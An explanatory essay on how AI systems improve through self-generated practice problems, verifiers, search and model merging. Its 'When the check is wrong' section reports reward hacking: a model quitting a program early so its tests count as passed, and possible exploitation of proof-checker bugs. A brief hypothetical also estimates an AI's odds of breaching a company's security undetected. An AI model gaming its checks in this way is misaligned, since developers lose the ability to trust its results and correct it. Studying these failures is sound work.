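The model learns from a problem only when some of its eight attempts pass and others fail. If all eight fail, the scores don't distinguish a near miss from nonsense, and if all eight pass, the model could already solve the problem.

Very hard problems are therefore expensive to learn from. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from attempts the developer has paid for. The problems also have to get harder as the model improves. Self-play in games raises the difficulty automatically, but a problem generator needs some other way to do so.

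### Theorems from random figures

Geometry proofs that a machine can check are scarce because translating human proofs into the right form takes a lot of work, as Trinh, Wu and He explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). Their system, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, avoided the shortage by using software to generate theorems together with their proofs, so nobody had to solve the problems first. The software drew random figures, and a deduction program applied the rules of geometry to find facts about them. The software then traced each fact back to the steps and the parts of the figure it depended on, which made up a theorem and its proof.

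Some proofs used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* describes how the software left such points out of the problem but kept them in the proof. This gave the network practice at deciding what to add to a figure, a creative part of geometry. For example, proving that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles is easy once someone draws a line from the top corner to the midpoint of the base, but that midpoint isn't part of the problem.

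DeepMind made 100 million of these proofs, almost 10 million of them with added points. Someone who did ten geometry problems a day for ten years would do about 36,500. AlphaGeometry then solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The average gold medallist solves 25.9, according to *AlphaGeometry*, a summary of the work.

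The first version of AlphaGeometry used a language that could not express some problems, such as those about moving points. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), by Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, describes how they extended the language to cover more of these problems. The new version beat the average gold medallist. So the first version was limited partly by its human-designed language, which no amount of practice would have fixed.

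### Practice made for a single problem

Most of mathematics has no program that can deduce so much from a random starting point, so DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof, began with problems that people had written. According to Boulay, Moulin and Chai, in *Alphaproof and the IMO*, DeepMind turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into 80 million in Lean by translating them automatically and varying their wording and logic. The translations didn't all have to be faithful, because a mistranslation produces a different problem, and Lean can check a proof of that one just as well.

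AlphaProof learned to find proofs by reinforcement learning on these problems. When it got stuck on one of the hardest, it generated millions of variants of that problem and trained on them until it could solve the original. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, call this technique test-time reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at that year's olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers acknowledge limitations with other kinds of difficult problems.

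AlphaProof made its own practice problems after it had seen the problem it had to solve, which partly answers the argument that examples run out in unfamiliar situations. The method worked, but it was extremely inefficient compared with a person, who doesn't need millions of practice problems to solve one. It also required days of practice and a verifier that was as reliable for the new problem as for the old ones.

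### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a way to train a language model on problems it writes itself. Each problem involves a short computer program, such as one that sorts a list and removes repeats, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3. Depending on the kind of problem, the model has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs.

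The system runs code to determine whether an answer is right and to filter out bad problems, discarding programs that crash, use unsafe operations or give different results each time. To keep the difficulty suitable, the reward for writing a problem is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or 0 if none do. A problem that a quarter of attempts solve gets a reward of 0.75, and one that every attempt solves gets 0.

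The additional training used only code, but the models' average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 or 15.2 points, depending on the starting model. A strict version of the deficit view would not predict that. However, mathematics and programming are closely related, and the starting models had already been trained on a lot of both.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) extends the idea to real software. One model plants a bug in a working code base, along with tests that define a correct repair, and then tries to fix it. When a repair fails, the partly repaired code becomes a new problem. The model's scores rose by 10.4 points on the SWE-bench Verified repair test and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It did better than a model with the same settings that trained on bug descriptions and tests supplied by people, and better than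 a version that kept practising on old bugs without making new ones.

*SWE-growth* (2026) points out that a valid bug can still teach the current model nothing. It therefore uses a more capable model as a teacher. The student first imitates the teacher's repairs on tasks where the teacher does better. The researchers then test the student again and apply reinforcement learning to tasks where it passes on only some attempts and still trails the teacher. This is a sensible way to improve a weaker model, but it wouldn't help the most capable model, which has no better model to learn from.

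### Open problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so OpenAI published results on about 9% of them.

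The work required little prompting or computing. Most results came from giving one prompt to one agent, as Dent notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average computing use at about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices.

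On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

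Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. OpenAI, by contrast, used single prompts. The reports leave open how much of the achievement was Alpöge's.

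These results are good evidence that heavy training can carry over to new problems, since nobody had published a solution for the models to copy. Defenders of the deficit view could be right that the proofs combine known techniques, as most human proofs do, but a limit that still allows a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not very reassuring. It is less clear how much of this ability came from machine-made problems, because OpenAI's announcement covers the model's reasoning and computing costs but not its training.

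### What people still supplied

Machine-made practice has not removed the need for human work, though it has changed what people need to provide:

| System | Made by machine | Made by people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million theorems with proofs | The rules of geometry and the language for stating problems |
| AlphaProof | 80 million formal problems | About 1 million original problems |
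| Absolute Zero | All the problems used in its self-play | The text that the starting model had read |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Bugs and the tests for them | The software that it broke and repaired |

AlphaGeometry's network was the only one trained entirely on machine-made data, and it could do only geometry. The more general systems started from a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. The Riemann proof also draws on most of the last 50 years of number theory, according to the mathematician Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites.

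This is less of a problem for the cost view than it may seem, because developers have already collected the human text on mathematics and programming and can reuse it for every new model. But a field with little written material and no verifier has neither advantage, and Reed argues that this is true of most work outside programming.

### When the check is wrong

A verifier can be reliable and still check the wrong thing. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural translation of the theorem into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

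That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. The opposite mistake is worse for training. If a translator assumed that a number is both positive and negative, any statement could be proved, and a model would earn its reward for a worthless proof.

About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

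*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) describes how volunteers ruled out such problems within a day. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

They needed several checkers because the kernel can have bugs. De Moura says AI agents are very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers had to deal with serious ones in August. Some people worried that an AI would exploit a bug to get a false theorem accepted instead of doing the work. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an agent try this without being told to. AI is now also helping to build the checkers. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker and a proof that the checker's method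 is consistent.

Software tests are much easier to cheat, because they check only some of the things a program might do. If a test checks only that a sorting function puts 3, 1, 2 in order, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. Exploiting a faulty measure of success like this is called *reward hacking*. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that learned during training to quit a program before all its tests had run, which the grader counted as a pass.

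More practice makes cheating on tests worse, since a model that makes millions of attempts will find more loopholes and be rewarded for using them. Developers can write better tests, but they first have to notice the cheating. A model that cheats may also be dangerous even if it hasn't learned to program well, because it has learned to get good scores in ways its developers didn't intend.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

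Training on successful attempts can also narrow the range of methods a model uses. Suppose a model tries a common method most of the time and an equally good but rarer one in 5% of attempts. In groups of eight attempts, the rare method will be missing about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Training on those groups reinforces only the common method, which makes the other still rarer. Later problems that need the rare method may become harder to solve.

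Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds.

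An invented example shows how both can be true. If the original model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set, it will solve about 92% of them at least once in 256 attempts at each. Suppose training then raises its chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half. Its score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but it can now solve only half the set, however often it tries.

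Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ProRL* when they trained a small model for longer on a wider variety of problems. The trained model solved some tasks that the original never solved, however many attempts they gave it. The two results are compatible if short, narrow training mostly sharpens existing skills and long, varied training can add new ones. But it is hard to show that an ability is completely new, because even hundreds of failures don't prove that the original model had no chance of succeeding.

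The distinction between learning a new skill and becoming more reliable at an old one matters less for judging danger than it sounds. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the whole job about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it will finish 82% of the time. The model could already do every step, but it can usually finish the job only after training. A hacker or a laboratory would care much more about that improvement than about where the skill came from.

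### Work without a quick check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. Mowshowitz quotes his post in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to doubt the last part. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They also argue that most tests of progress towards self-improving AI measure only work that is easy to check.

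Their evidence is recent but limited. It comes from the first round of an evaluation that they plan to repeat with better models, and reviewers reject plenty of human papers too. Even so, the result fits what one would expect from the training loop, because a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error but can't quickly check whether a research question was worth asking.

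The boundary between the two kinds of task can also move. Checking a proof used to require a human referee, and much of mathematics became machine-checkable only after people had spent years building Mathlib. The same may happen in other fields if someone can write down what counts as success. Some checks would still be slow, such as the clinical trials that Kapoor and colleagues mention, which can take years to establish whether a drug works.

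## Brute-force search and selective search

Being able to check answers quickly is useful after training as well as during it. A machine that can tell good answers from bad ones can search through a great many candidates, so it may manage with worse judgement than a person has about where to look. Search would then be a second way to gain competence, alongside practice. Chess is a good test of this idea because psychologists have measured how people search for a move and programmers have tried very different ways of searching.

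### How chess masters search

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 possible continuations, according to Gobet's *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998).

Gobet repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players. The masters mentioned an average of 58 positions in about 11 minutes, and players two levels below them mentioned 57. But the masters considered only 3.2 different first moves, about half as many as those weaker players, and looked slightly further ahead.

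In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) offer the explanation that masters see the good moves almost at once, while weaker players spend their time analysing bad ones. The researchers showed three players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur 8 and a beginner 4. With the pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. The master had apparently remembered familiar groups of pieces, built up over years of play.

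Later studies found that strong players can search a lot when they need to. In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players complex positions and concluded that earlier work had "vastly underestimated experts' search potential". In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) also found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, though their results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

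### Trying every move, or only the promising ones

Chess programs traditionally worked the other way. Plaat recalls that generations of programmers learned to try every move, because a harmless-looking move may begin a deep attack. The program looks several moves ahead, scores each final position, and works backwards on the assumption that both sides pick their best option. *Alpha-beta search* gets the same answer with less work. If the program already has a move that guarantees a draw, and finds a reply that defeats a second move, it can drop the second move without examining other replies. With 35 legal moves a turn, looking eight turns ahead (four by each side) produces about 2.25 trillion final positions. Alpha-beta search can cut that to about 3 million if it tries the best moves first.

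*Monte Carlo tree search*, which AlphaZero uses, deliberately neglects most moves. It builds a tree of continuations one position at a time and puts most of its effort into the promising ones. At each position, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. In a position with 100 visits and c = 1, a move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and 80 visits scores 0.57. Another move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and 15 visits scores 0.64, so the search tries it next even though its results have been slightly worse. An untried move with P = 0.001 scores only 0.01, and the search may never try it.

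The table compares how many positions each kind of player examines. The Deep Blue figure comes from *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, and the 2017 figures come from Silver and colleagues.

| Player | Positions per second |
|---|---|
| Masters in Gobet's experiment | 0.08 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 80,000 |
| Stockfish (2017) | 70 million |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 200 million |

Gobet counted only positions that players mentioned aloud, so the human figure is probably too low. Even so, Deep Blue made up for its weaker judgement by examining roughly a billion positions for every one that a person did, and it beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½. IBM had also hired more grandmasters as advisers and improved the program's scoring of positions after it lost to him the year before.

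AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions. Silver and colleagues call this arguably a more "human-like" approach. That is fair compared with Stockfish, but AlphaZero still examined about a million times as many positions per second as Gobet's masters. Examining fewer positions also doesn't necessarily mean using less compute, because AlphaZero ran each one through a large neural network. AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish did from extra thinking time, so its better judgement made search more productive as well as reducing the need for it.

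### Chess without looking ahead

Researchers can measure how much of a program's skill is in its network by switching off the search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. The paper used Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead over an opponent means an expected score of about 76%.

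| Program | Picking the network's likeliest move | Picking the move that leads to the best-rated position | Searching 400 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By these ratings, AlphaZero with search should score about 98% against its own network playing its first-choice moves without search. This matters for the deficit view because search can correct some of the errors that a network makes in new situations. Even when a position is unfamiliar, search can use the rules of chess to work out exactly what position each move leads to.

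Training can also replace much of the search a program would otherwise do when it makes a decision. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish rate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, which took about 8,864 days (24 years) of computing time. They trained a network of 270 million weights to predict the ratings. The network evaluated each legal move without looking further ahead, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

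Ruoss and colleagues call that grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run high and nobody has tested such networks in games at classical time limits. The network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks, playing without search, won 5–0 against a person rated just over 2100. This is good evidence of strong play, but five games against one opponent are too few to show whether the network plays at master or grandmaster level.

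In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the network that learned from Stockfish was still about 400 points weaker than Stockfish itself, and the best programs still search. In April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better network design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating and led to tournament wins over Stockfish. Even a small amount of search may help considerably. Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71% of the puzzles Leela's network got wrong, the winning move was its second choice, so a search limited to the network's top two moves would have considered it.

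### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards of different sizes. On the largest board, 9 × 9, he varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move, until it was searching only one position.

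Here is what that rate would mean for three programs of equal strength, in invented units of compute:

| Training | Each move | Total for 10,000 moves | Total for 1 billion moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 225 | 3.25 million | 225 billion |
| 10 million | 15 | 10.15 million | 15 billion |
| 100 million | 1 | 100 million | 1.1 billion |

Someone who needs only 10,000 moves is better off with light training and heavy search. For a billion moves, the most heavily trained program needs about 1/200 as much compute as the least trained one. A company with millions of users therefore has good reason to train heavily, while someone with one very important problem may do better to put more compute into search.

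Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised at how easily one replaced the other. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

The figure of 15 may not hold for other tasks. Hex has simple rules, and the boards were small enough for Jones to compare his programs with perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but those results cover only training. Even in Hex, the gains from more search eventually levelled off for any one network, so a badly trained program could not necessarily reach perfect play by searching more.

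### Many attempts by a language model

A language model can search by reasoning for longer. It writes out an approach, finds a mistake and tries something else, much as a chess player considers a line of moves and then abandons it. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel, which uses more computing power but takes no longer than the slowest attempt. They then need a way to choose among the answers.

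If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

so a model that nearly always fails once will succeed 63% of the time over 100 tries. With 300 tries it succeeds 95% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a reliable verifier picks out the right answer.

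Attempts by the same model are often not independent, because they share its blind spots. For example, a model might have a 2% chance per attempt on half the problems in a set and no chance on the rest, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts at each problem, it will have solved about 43% of the set, compared with 63% if it had a 1% chance on every problem. More attempts can never take it past 50%.

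Without a verifier, developers can choose the most common answer among many attempts. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread across ten different wrong answers, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common in 100 attempts. But this method is useless when only 1% of attempts are right. It also does harm when a model makes the same mistake most of the time, because it selects the mistake and makes it look well supported.

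Repeated attempts can be cheap compared with expert labour. OpenAI's ten mathematical advances in August had an average token cost of about $200 each. At that price per attempt, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time would cost $20,000 on average to solve, which is not much for an important result.

Long reasoning has been less impressive in chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words, and named OpenAI's o3 as the best such reasoner. Stronger models have come out since April, but a chess program can still examine thousands of positions in the time it takes a language model to write a paragraph about one, and its record of where the pieces stand is always correct.

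### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

A recent contest in mathematics shows how far search can get when answers are easy to check. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

Mathematicians study its rational points, the solutions where x and y are both fractions. A curve's *rank* is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

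Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, but he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, working with an unreleased version of Claude, found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, they used a relatively simple prompt, although both knew the field well.

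Others then joined the search. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported an estimate by Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, that he and others had searched about 10^19 curves. They have found three of rank at least 32. Anyone can check such a find, because its discoverers can list the points. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists all 32 points for a curve found by Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, and a computer can quickly confirm that they lie on the curve and are independent.

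Yet the searchers were selective about which curves they tried. All the new records depend on a technique Elkies developed in 2006, which slices a particular surface to produce curves of unusually high rank. For years his surface was the only one known to work well, until Li found several others, starting in August. Elkies's technique narrowed the search, and AI helped people carry it out much faster.

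Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* had listed rank 30 as an open problem in the hope that an AI would solve it through a useful new idea. The record was broken, but Quanta Magazine found no sign that anyone, human or computer, had an idea that would settle whether ranks are bounded. More searching can't settle it, because finding a curve of rank 33 would not prove that ranks are unbounded, and failing to find one would not prove that none exists. This is a limit on what examples can prove, so it is little evidence of whether AI could find the missing argument. AI has found some very deep arguments this year.

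### When more search doesn't help

Search helps little when nobody can recognise a good answer. Even a fairly good verifier may not be enough if right answers are rare. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the verifier will accept about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 17% chance of being right. More attempts produce more of both but don't change that percentage.

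Actions that people can't undo are another obstacle. An AI trying to get past a company's security might fail harmlessly many times, but each failure carries some risk of alerting a defender. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the whole effort, the chance of ever succeeding is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

With unlimited free attempts it would be close to 100%.

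Search can also fail when there are too many options. In chess, with 35 moves a turn, a program that examines every continuation can look only about four turns further ahead on a computer a million times faster. If each step offered 1,000 options, as many real decisions do, the same speedup would add only two steps. Selective search goes deeper by ignoring most options, but it then depends on how well it chooses which to consider. When Miłosz and colleagues gave Leela's network more practice, it learned to solve puzzles where it had already ranked the winning move second or third, but none where it had originally given the solution less than about a 5% chance.

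## Copying, merging and pooling what many copies learn

The cost view relies heavily on the fact that developers pay for training only once but for search at every decision. It also assumes that many copies can practise at once and combine what they learn. Copying a model is easy, but combining what separate copies have learned is much harder.

### Paying once for practice

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, who would reach retirement age early in the course and could only ever work on one project at a time. An AI company can do the equivalent because it spreads the expense over billions of sessions:

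cost per session = training cost / number of sessions + cost of running one session

If, hypothetically, training an AI in a skill cost $1 billion and 10 billion sessions used that skill, the training would add 10 cents to the cost of each session. If only 10,000 sessions ever needed it, as might happen with one laboratory's way of preparing slides, the training would add $100,000 per session.

The same reasoning applies to practice time. Suppose a skill takes a person 10,000 hours to learn and a machine 10 million. A developer could run 10,000 copies of the machine for 1,000 hours each, which takes about six weeks, and then copy the result without further practice. If a million copies go to work, the total comes to 10 hours of practice per copy. Training 1,000 people would take the same 10 million hours. Training a million people would take 10 billion hours, 1,000 times the machine's total,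 even though the machine learns 1,000 times less efficiently.

This assumes that 10,000 copies practising side by side learn as much as one copy practising for 10 million hours, and that the copies find out quickly how well they did.

### Identical copies

Copying a model's weights loses no information, so the same model can run on any suitable machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (2023) calls digital models immortal for this reason. A person's knowledge depends on one particular brain and dies with it. However, an exact copy of a model also has every error and gap of the original, and a trick that works against one copy should work against them all until someone retrains them.

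Copies can also learn together. Each one computes a change to its weights from different data, and then all of them apply the average change, so they stay identical. OpenAI Five's parallel training worked much like this.

Averaging helps because one copy's experience is a noisy guide. Suppose the right change to a weight is +1, but each copy's proposal is off by about 10 in a random direction. The average of n proposals is off by about

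10 / √n

which is 1 for 100 copies and 0.1 for 10,000. Beyond that, extra copies hardly improve the change, and the copies can't work out the next one until they have made this one. So 10,000 copies don't learn 10,000 times as fast as one.

They also learn less if their errors are alike, as they may well be when the copies have the same weights and do similar work. If r is the correlation between any two copies' errors, n copies are worth only

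n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about 10, and no number of copies is worth more than that. Developers can reduce the overlap by giving copies very different tasks, but a product's users mostly choose the tasks themselves.

### Sentences and trillions of bits

Hinton thinks this kind of sharing gives machines an enormous advantage. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. Daniliants's *Hinton*, a summary of one of his lectures, puts the human rate at about 100 bits per sentence. At that rate, a trillion bits would take 10 billion sentences, or nearly 1,600 years of talking at one sentence every five seconds.

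The comparison exaggerates how much information the copies share. A token is one choice out of perhaps 130,000, so it contains at most about 17 bits, and a copy that has just read a million tokens has taken in at most about 17 million bits. Its update may be a trillion bits long, but it can't contain more new information than the tokens did. The copies could have shared the same information by sending one another the text.

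When copies average their changes, each gets some benefit from what the others read without having to read it too. A person can email a colleague a book in a second, but the colleague still needs days to read it and maybe months of practice to use it well. The copies' advantage over people is large, though much smaller than a trillion to 100.

### Merging models that trained apart

Averaging is safest when the copies do it after every small change. In *merging*, developers train specialists separately for weeks and combine their weights only at the end. Combining the weights takes almost no computing, but the specialists normally have to start from the same base model, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and averaging unmatched neurons produces nonsense. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging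 for Large Language Models* that models from different bases need their neurons aligned first.

In a common method called task arithmetic, developers subtract the base model's weights from each specialist's to find what its training changed. They then add up the changes:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (sum of the specialists' changes)

Here λ is a number that sets how strongly to apply them. With n specialists, λ = 1/n gives a plain average.

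*Interference* occurs when specialist models have conflicting changes to the same weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, mathematics training raises it to 0.70 and programming training lowers it to 0.30. Averaging the two specialists returns the weight to 0.50, which cancels both changes. A method called TIES discards small changes and, where the remaining ones differ in direction, keeps only those in the direction with the larger total change.

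In an early large-scale study, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight specialist models, at sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. Merging worked better with larger models and better base models. On kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on, a model merged from eight large specialists often did better than a single model trained on all the specialists' tasks.

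Later results were much worse. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 random groups of eight specialists. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one skill lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% of the originals. In a separate experiment on eight language tests, averaging lowered one specialist's score from 84.5 to 12.7 on a test of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would have scored about 50.

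Larger models didn't reliably merge better. The average loss from plain averaging grew from 13.7% to 19.0% between the 3-billion and 14-billion versions of one model family, although it shrank with size in another. The choice of tasks mattered much more than the choice of method. Collapse was associated with differences in how the specialists represented their inputs internally, and had little to do with how often their weight changes conflicted. *Twin-Merging* (2024) had already found hints of this, with performance falling by 3.21% even when the specialists had changed entirely different parts of the network. The single-weight example is therefore only part of the explanation.

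More practice can also make merging worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training image specialists for longer raised their own accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but made the merged models about 3% less accurate under several common merging methods. This weakens the case for having specialists practise heavily on their own before combining them. Merging whatever models happen to be available also brings little gain. Hitit and colleagues combined up to 12 public variants of each of four models, and the only method that reliably helped, task arithmetic, generally improved average scores by less than 1%.

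### Distilling several specialists into one

Developers now often use distillation to combine specialists. The student writes its own answer to a question, and the specialist in that subject gives the probabilities it would have assigned to each next token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's, by reducing

Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the specialist's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. If the student gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, this is

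0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31

and it would be zero if they agreed. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give it one score for a whole answer. Because it works on its own answers, it also gets advice about the mistakes it really makes.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering from one starting model, then distilled them into a student. The student recovered 94% of the specialists' gains. In two of the subjects it reached about the specialist's level after 25,000 to 30,000 examples, while a model that practised all three skills together by reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000. Those counts exclude the practice that produced the specialists. A model with 309 billion weights, trained with the same method, matched or beat its teachers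 on five of seven tests.

Specialists are harder to combine once they have diverged. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked with six specialists that had received much more separate training. The table shows how much of the specialists' gains each method recovered, though the two teams calculated their averages slightly differently.

| Method | Three specialists, Ma and colleagues | Six heavily trained specialists, Liang and colleagues |
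|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of weights | 33% | 24% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 37% |
| Standard distillation | 94% | 30% |
| Liang and colleagues' distillation | – | 97% |

This version starts from an average of all the models, which makes a poor final model but resembles every teacher a little. It then focuses on questions that a specialist gets right and the original student got wrong, gives each teacher equal weight, and uses a frozen copy of the starting point as an extra teacher to discourage forgetting. The specialists had gained only about 3.6 points on average, so 97% of the gain is a smaller improvement than it sounds. Most of the tests were also the company's own.

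Several AI developers already train a single student model to learn from many specialist teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model made from seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one made from twelve. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the same approach, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts its number of teachers at more than ten. The student in Fang, Hong and colleagues' *Latent-MOPD* (2026) beat the best teacher on most of the tests, although it was no larger.

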